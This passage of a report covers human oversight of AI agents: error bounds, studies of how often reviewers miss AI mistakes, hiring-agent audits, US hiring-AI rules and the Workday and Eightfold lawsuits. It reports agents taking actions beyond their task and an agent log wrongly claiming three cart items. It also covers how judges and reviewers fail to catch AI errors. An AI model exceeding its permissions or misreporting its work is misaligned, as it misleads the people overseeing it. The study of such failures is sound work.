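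Traces reviewed before a minor update still have some value, but nobody can tell how much without reviewing new ones. Frequent updates therefore limit how low an error rate an organisation can claim. A clinic that reads 50 traces a month and updates its agent every three months never has more than 150 from one version, so its upper bound on the error rate never falls below 2%. To lower it, the clinic could read more traces after each update or update less often.

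Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy anticipates regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and allows the company to use clinical outcomes in training the AI. But the contract defines its review phases by number of patients, regardless of which version served them. Physicians could approve most of the first 250 cases from one version, and a later version could then send prescriptions without prior review.

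The clinic can't assume that its judge will work equally well on the new version either. Fiedler tested judges on two models' answers to biology questions, using a score that is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the better one appear worse with high confidence. Arawjo shows that a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters can still produce a false but statistically significant difference. After an update, people need to label a fresh sample of the new version's traces before the clinic relies on the judge's scores.

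Subgroups need their own samples for much the same reason. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to groups such as age bands. If Doctronic's first 250 patients were spread evenly over its nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in a class would put the upper bound on its error rate at 10%. Reviewing 250 in every class, as Utah now seems to require, would lower that bound to 1.2% if no errors were found.

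Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so across nine independent classes, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 37%. To be 95% confident in all nine bounds at once, the state would have to replace the 3 in the rule of three with about 5.2, which raises the bound for each class to 2.1%.

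## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments, people who check an AI system's work often miss between 40% and 75% of its errors. Most of these experiments are small, and none tested an agent that renews prescriptions. But they give a clinic little reason to assume that a physician who reads a trace will notice the errors in it. Attempts to improve review have had mixed results, and some made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

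### Clinicians checking AI advice

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, which puts reviewer sensitivity at 25–35%. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

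In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong AI advice makes physicians' diagnoses worse (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group matched the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

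Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

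Google's study of its medical system AMIE more closely resembles supervision of an agent. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It drafted a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and plan, and an experienced physician later edited these and decided whether to send the message. The same physicians also oversaw junior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rules, and they did not know who or what had done each interview.

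The overseers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overseers' decisions favourably in only half of scenarios, and most often objected that the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately. Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. An automated rater found AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in about 82% of scenarios, so the overseers had more opportunities to worsen a correct diagnosis than to fix a wrong one.

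Still, AMIE with an overseer scored better than the human groups with overseers, and overseeing it took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study. The overseers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. Vedadi and colleagues caution that overseers and raters may have had different ideas of what the notes were for.

### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

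In the largest of these experiments, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five job candidates to interview, with four minutes to read the CVs. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. The researchers signalled race through names and club memberships, and simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of bias.

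People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones, but they followed biased recommendations closely. For high-status jobs, a moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and people showed no resistance, favouring them 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, people resisted slightly, favouring them 90% of the time. The effect was almost as strong when the AI's bias favoured non-white candidates.

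These participants were not professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no measurable difference. Their task was also harder in one respect than checking a drug list. The candidates were similarly qualified, so each choice was defensible on its own and the bias appeared only across many choices.

### People reading agents' traces

Few experiments have tested how well people catch errors in the traces of agents that take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one,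 and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

In the third study, participants had about five minutes to decide whether each finished answer was right. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace display. They also rejected two of 24 correct answers.

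Programmers did somewhat worse at catching a coding agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

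People also approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered ordinary permission prompts approved 96 of the 238 prompts (40%) for actions beyond the agent's task.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Trust in the suggestion is the best-documented reason people miss an AI system's errors. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that participants would find the system credible. But trust need not be conscious. In the hiring experiment, even people who called the AI's recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

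Cited sources can make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, then showed them an AI's answers with their sources. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answers in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one did. The sample is small, but the result is a warning for any review system in which an AI cites its evidence. Citations make a claim quicker to check but also more persuasive, so reviewers have to look for what the cited record leaves out.

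Time pressure probably matters too, but none of these experiments compared people who had different amounts of time. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more review can reduce safety by adding to reviewers' workload, so an agent that refers 500 actions a day to a person may be riskier than one that refers five.

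Errors are also much rarer in practice than in experiments. They were in 22% of the drafts that Biro and colleagues used and in half of the altered set of diagnostic recommendations, but in only 2% of the invented clinic's refills, where a physician would approve about 50 for each one she should stop. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Reviewers in practice may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than participants in experiments, who often know they are being tested.

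Missing context causes errors that effort alone can't fix. The aquarium offers cheaper tickets to Washington state residents, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent asked. Physicians overseeing AMIE complained that they could not easily contact the patient to get missing information.

A display that shows only a conclusion has a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but many still missed the defects when the checks passed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. In 80 reports, including some of those 31,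 users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Better displays can save time, but the evidence that they help people catch more errors is weak. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three handmade summaries of an agent's trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

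| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best but took about a third longer. Each summary was used for different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. The flowchart probably did worst because it made the agent's steps seem reasonable, which often led participants to accept a wrong answer.

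In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same as with the ordinary display. They caught errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Green ticks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly counted as met may have reassured them. A clinic that adopted such a display would save physicians time but might also make them more confident when they miss an error.

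Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. The dermatology physicians did this, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when they had been right and the AI wrong, they still gave up their answer 35% of the time, so deciding first did not fully protect them. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders and found that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. A more certain benefit of deciding first is that it records what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence her. However, it takes roughly as much work as doing the case from scratch, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

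Planted errors might keep reviewers alert, but possibly not for long. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed one of 11, but only six people contributed to that figure, so it is very uncertain. Feedback looks more promising. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of this. A clinic could tell its physician the same day whether she caught a planted error, and would also get the measure of her sensitivity that it needs.

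Adding a second reviewer doubles the review time but usually less than doubles the errors caught. Two people who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if their misses were independent. Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the coding study, the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. If half of an agent's errors were as hard to catch as the defect in the 8% task and the other half were as easy as the one in the 75% task, one reviewer would catch about 42% of them and two would catch about 55%. A second reviewer with different information, such as a pharmacist with the dispensing history, should add more than another physician looking at the same screen.

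Requiring reviewers to give reasons may help less than hoped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants for a written reason with every answer, and participants readily justified approving wrong ones. A reviewer can easily write "The process looks reasonable" without checking anything. A clinic would do better to require a specific fact, such as the date of the newest letter and the drugs it lists.

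Training has not removed the problem either. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, which is probably much more than a provider would offer to meet the AI Act's duty on automation bias. The training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who defied stereotypes by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

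Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registration of a follow-up trial, describes a different approach, in which physicians see the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If a refill agent missed a drug in a letter, for example, nothing about the omission would turn the signal amber.

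Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, those who wrote their own policies for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of its overreach than those who answered ordinary prompts. A clinic that lets physicians pre-approve classes of refill should therefore test what those approvals let through.

### What an override rate can mean

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers override the AI because it is easy to count, but this rate doesn't measure what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. If two clinics each handle 2,000 refills a month and the physician at each rejects 20, both have an override rate of 1%. But the first physician may have caught all 20 of the agent's errors, while the second caught only 20 of 80, so 60 bad prescriptions went out.

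A low override rate can mean that the AI is rarely wrong. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, so a perfect reviewer would have overridden it only 2.3% of the time. But a low rate can also accompany poor review. AMIE's overseers rarely refused to send a message, and other physicians thought half of their decisions were poor.

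High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so low use does not necessarily mean the drafts were wrong. Doctors also edit for style. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. A clinic should count safety corrections separately from wording changes.

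Disagreement among reviewers limits how often an agent can agree with them. While developing AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues had three people label whether each turn of a conversation contained individual medical advice, and agreement was 80%. Utah's physicians also differed over some renewals. Suppose each physician independently misjudges 5% of refills. Two physicians would then agree with each other about 90% of the time, and a flawless agent would agree with either of them only 95% of the time, so it would fail Legion Health's first threshold of more than 98%. If physicians like these agreed with an agent 99% of the time after seeing its answer, they would most likely be deferring to it.

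To tell a good agent from an inattentive reviewer, the clinic needs evidence from outside the review. It can plant errors in the queue and have another clinician judge a random sample of approved refills without seeing the agent's or the first physician's decisions. Mouse and keyboard records are a poor substitute. In the coding study, neither typing speed nor cursor movement distinguished people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Those who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

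### Does human oversight give cover to bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the technology policy scholar Ben Green argues from this kind of evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Blame can fall instead on reviewers who had little chance of catching the error. Green proposes that, before the public approves a system, the agency must justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works.

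Several later findings support him. In Biro and colleagues' study, most of the doctors missed each error, even though they would have been responsible for the messages they sent. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, researchers from the hiring experiment argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct an AI's bias.

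People who design review systems are more hopeful. Vedadi and colleagues hold that a physician can remain accountable for decisions without supervising a conversation live, if she has a structured note, the full transcript and the power to edit or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that major agent platforms are moving beyond approve-or-reject decisions. Amazon's, for example, can let a person change the details of an action before it runs. Microsoft argues for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. How much work that saves depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39% of cases and the other 30%.

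The more optimistic research has shown that people and AI together can outperform people alone. The dermatologists improved by 12 percentage points on average, which a clinic shouldn't dismiss. But a higher average doesn't establish that people catch the AI's mistakes, and oversight rules depend on them doing so. On that question Green's argument is stronger, at least until an organisation measures its own reviewers. If the clinic plants 40 errors and its physician catches 12, it should not claim that her approval makes the agent safe, or blame her for the next error she misses.

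## What should be reviewed when an agent screens job applicants?

When an agent screens job applicants, the employer should review the shortlist and a random sample of the applicants the agent rejected, and compare how often different groups advance. Recruiters normally open only the shortlist, so even if they catch every error in it, they won't find the good candidates the agent left out. New York City requires employers to publish group comparisons, and Colorado plans to give rejected applicants access to human review from January 2027, but none of the main US rules requires anyone to sample the rejections.

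### Where applicants drop out unseen

Suppose an invented employer uses an agent to fill customer service jobs. The agent drafts the job description, searches a database of past applicants, ranks the people it finds, invites the best to apply, and gives a recruiter a shortlist of everyone who applied. People can drop out at each step:

| Step | Who can drop out unseen | What a person should review |
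|---|---|---|
| Job description | People who lack something the job doesn't need | Every requirement, before the agent uses it |
| Search | People who describe the same skills in other words | The search terms, and a sample of profiles that didn't match |
| Ranking | People with low scores, and people whose CVs the software couldn't read | A sample of low scores, and every missing score |
| Outreach | People the agent doesn't contact | A sample of those people, and all failed messages |
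| Shortlist | Applicants below the cut-off | A random sample of rejected applicants |

Commercial software already does several of these steps. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters, and Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting and labels the applicant "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". An employer should check what happens to applicants labelled "pending" or "unable to score", because a recruiter who sorts by score may never reach someone whose CV the software failed to read.

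Reviewers should check the job description in full because its mistakes affect every later step. If the agent adds "no career gaps", it may use that requirement to search, rank and reject, and each rejection will look consistent with the stated criteria. People who drop out during search or outreach are the hardest to review because they never applied and the employer has no record of rejecting them. The employer can find them only if it has kept the search terms and can run the search again.

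The recruiter's feedback is also one-sided. She can tell the vendor that someone on the shortlist was a poor match, but not that the agent rejected someone good. If the vendor uses her feedback to adjust the agent, the agent may get better at avoiding weak candidates while rejecting as many strong ones as before.

### Re-reading a sample of rejections

Suppose 1,000 people apply over a year, and the agent advances 170 and rejects 830. Software draws 200 of the rejected applicants at random and mixes in 50 who advanced, so reviewers can't assume every file was a rejection. Two recruiters then judge the files without seeing the agent's scores, reasons or decisions, using the same blind procedure that the clinic used to check its language model judge.

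If they find 20 of the 200 rejected applicants suitable, the employer can estimate that the agent rejected about 83 suitable people, or 10% of the 830. The 95% interval runs from about 50 to 125 people. If they also find 40 of the 50 advanced applicants suitable, about 136 of the 170 were suitable. That makes about 219 suitable applicants in total, of whom the agent rejected about 38%. A recruiter who read only the shortlist would have found four in five candidates suitable and might have thought the agent was doing well.

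Not all 83 rejections were avoidable. If the employer can interview only 170 people, even a perfect agent would have rejected 49 of the 219. The other 34 were rejected because the agent gave their places to people the recruiters considered unsuitable. An employer that reports wrongful rejections should also report how many interview places it had.

"Suitable" here means that two recruiters thought so, which doesn't establish that the person would have done the job well. If the employer has always undervalued experience gained abroad, its recruiters may make the same mistake as the agent. Hiding applicants' names may not hide their race. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on his CV. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that this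 could have indicated his race. The employer could show reviewers the degree without the college's name, but this would also remove some relevant information.

Employers should review the agent's rejections while jobs are still open, so that they can interview anyone it wrongly rejected. If they wait for the annual audit, they can improve the agent but can do little for those applicants.

### Comparing groups of applicants

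A single trace can reveal a bad reason for a rejection, but bias against a group may appear only across many choices, as in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. Employers have to compare selection rates between groups to find it.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants fall into two groups of 500, and the agent advances 100 from the first group and 70 from the second. The selection rates are 20% and 14%. The impact ratio, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group:

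impact ratio = 14% / 20% = 0.70

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.70 does not prove that the agent or the employer broke the law.

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time if everyone had the same 17% probability of advancing. If ten of 50 people had advanced from one group and seven of 50 from the other, the ratio would also be 0.70, but a gap that large would occur about half the time. Even with 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.93, so the true ratio could be above 0.8.

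The ratio also doesn't show why the groups' results differ. The second group may have had fewer people with a licence the job requires, or the agent may have penalised something irrelevant. US law recognises claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended it. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, but applicants can still win if a less harmful alternative would have worked as well.

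The sample of rejections can help explain the gap. Suppose 96 of the 200 re-read files came from the first group and 104 from the second, and the recruiters found six suitable applicants in the first set and 14 in the second. Across all the rejected files, that implies about 25 wrongful rejections in the first group and 58 in the second. If 80% of the people who advanced in each group were suitable, the first group had about 105 suitable applicants and the second about 114. The agent advanced 76% of the suitable people in the first group but only 49% in the second, so a shortage of qualified people would not explain the lower rate. However, a difference of six against 14 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, so the employer should re-read more files before drawing a firm conclusion. It should also read the traces for the suitable applicants the agent rejected to find out why.

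A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove fairness either. If the search, the ranking and the shortlist each have a ratio of 0.9, each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An agent could also advance both groups at the same rate while choosing the best people from one and nearly random people from the other. Employers should therefore calculate the ratio for each step and for the whole process, and compare the groups' error rates as well as their selection rates.

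All of this requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but many decline to state their race or sex. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the main problems they had automating New York City's audits.

### What US rules require

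EU law classes recruitment as high-risk, but the United States has no equivalent federal law on AI in hiring. Employers there have to follow general discrimination law and a few state and city rules:

| Rule | Status | Review | Disclosure | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Independent bias audit within a year before use | Notice to candidates and a public summary of the audit | No general duty to log each decision |
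| California's employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | No compulsory audit, but bias testing can count as evidence | No new notice to applicants | Data from automated decisions, for four years |
| California's privacy regulations | Existing users must follow the automated-decision rules by January 2027 | Risk assessment | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | Documented risk assessment |
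| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Meaningful human review | Notice before use, and an explanation of adverse outcomes | Records, for three years |

Local Law 144's audits must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

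The city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters formally make the decisions can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply, though this is hard to justify for applicants whose files nobody opened.

California's employment regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They don't require a bias audit, but the quality, scope and date of an employer's testing, and its response to the results, can matter in a discrimination case. If an employer found a ratio of 0.70 and did nothing, its own test could be used as evidence against it. Failing to test can also count against an employer.

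The state's privacy regulations cover larger businesses and some that trade heavily in personal data. The automated-decision rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person in an important decision, including hiring. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who opens only the top-ranked files probably doesn't meet this test for the other applicants. Applicants can opt out in some cases, but not when the employer uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, provided the tool works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

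Colorado enacted SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace its broader 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), including those on hiring, promotion and pay (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). Employers must give notice and explanations, keep records, correct data and provide meaningful human review (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*).

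The start date of Colorado's law is uncertain because it depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law. Colorado proposed draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Employers will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it is knowing or repeated, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

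New York City's Local Law 144 requires a comparison between groups but doesn't require anyone to reconsider an individual rejection. Colorado provides for individual review but, as Epstein Becker Green explains, has dropped the annual impact assessments that its 2024 law would have required. An employer that reviews only the applicants who object will learn little about the rest.

### How Local Law 144 worked in practice

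Few employers have published anything under Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

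Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might use no covered tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the rules, or might be ignoring them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may mean that most tools pass, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

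The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. If all 17 were real violations, the department found about 6% of the total.

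DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants to these employers often don't know they have grounds to complain. To find undisclosed use, the city would have to check employers that have published nothing, for example by asking for their software contracts and settings.

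The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Who did Workday's software score?

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI disadvantages Black, female, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies this and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

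In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. She also considered the system's effect on older applicants a question common to all of them, however much weight each employer gave its results. The decision was preliminary and based mainly on Mobley's allegations.

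Lin expanded the case in June 2026 by allowing claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its technology evaluates only qualifications, not protected traits. That reply doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, since an employment gap can count against disabled applicants even if the software has no record of their disability. In July, Lin refused to let Workday file an early appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

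The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Much of the dispute now concerns missing records. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Each customer chooses which features to switch on, so someone would have to match each application with the customer's settings on that date and any score the software produced.

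A score alone wouldn't show that it affected the decision. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs consider a sign of automated screening. A record of whether a recruiter opened the applicant's file and whether they sorted applicants by score would be much stronger evidence than how quickly the rejection arrived.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. The people who joined the lawsuit know their own ages, but calculating an impact ratio also requires the ages of all other applicants, including those who advanced. An employer that never collects ages can't check whether its agent disadvantages older people, though it may avoid using age directly.

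The plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, but also from nearly 500 that had not. As Workday argues, this weakens any argument based on rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the scores had no effect. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Rejection is therefore common with or without AI. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the feature on and at similar employers with it off.

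### Did Eightfold produce consumer reports?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, in California in January 2026. Their case doesn't depend on bias. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. An employer that buys a report covered by the Act must tell the applicant and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute errors.

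Plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that the company collected data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from 0 to 5, and discarded low-ranked candidates before anyone saw their applications, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gave people labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

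Eightfold asked the federal court now handling the case to dismiss these claims. In its July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it said it is a software company that does not build files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports.

The court has to decide whether the Act covers such a company, which depends partly on where the data behind each score came from. Records showing that the software compared only the applicant's CV with the job posting would support Eightfold's defence, while records showing that it added information from other websites or past employers would support the plaintiffs. The employer's records could also show what it received from Eightfold and whether anyone looked at more than the score before rejecting the applicant.

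## What must a trace contain for an outsider to reconstruct a decision?

An outsider can reconstruct an agent's decision if the trace records what information the agent received, what it did, which versions and rules applied, and what the human reviewer saw. The dispute over which applicants Workday's software scored is partly about missing records of this kind. Even a full trace has limits, because its owner may be able to rewrite it, the agent's explanation may be wrong, and a second run may produce a different result.

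### The fields and the questions they answer

Suppose the refill with the missed diuretic needed a physician's approval, and she gave it. Two weeks later the patient is in hospital with dangerously high potassium. Her family thinks the clinic ignored the cardiologist's letter, the physician says nobody showed it to her, and the clinic blames its software vendor. A trace that could settle most of this might look as follows:

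| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the disputed refill |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step identifiers | Which events belong together, and which led to which? | Run 8841, step 3, using the results of step 2 |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | 09:14:11 |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | What exactly was running? | Exact model version, prompt 12, September drug database |
| Instructions in force | What was the agent supposed to do? | "Check all current drugs, including any in recent letters" |
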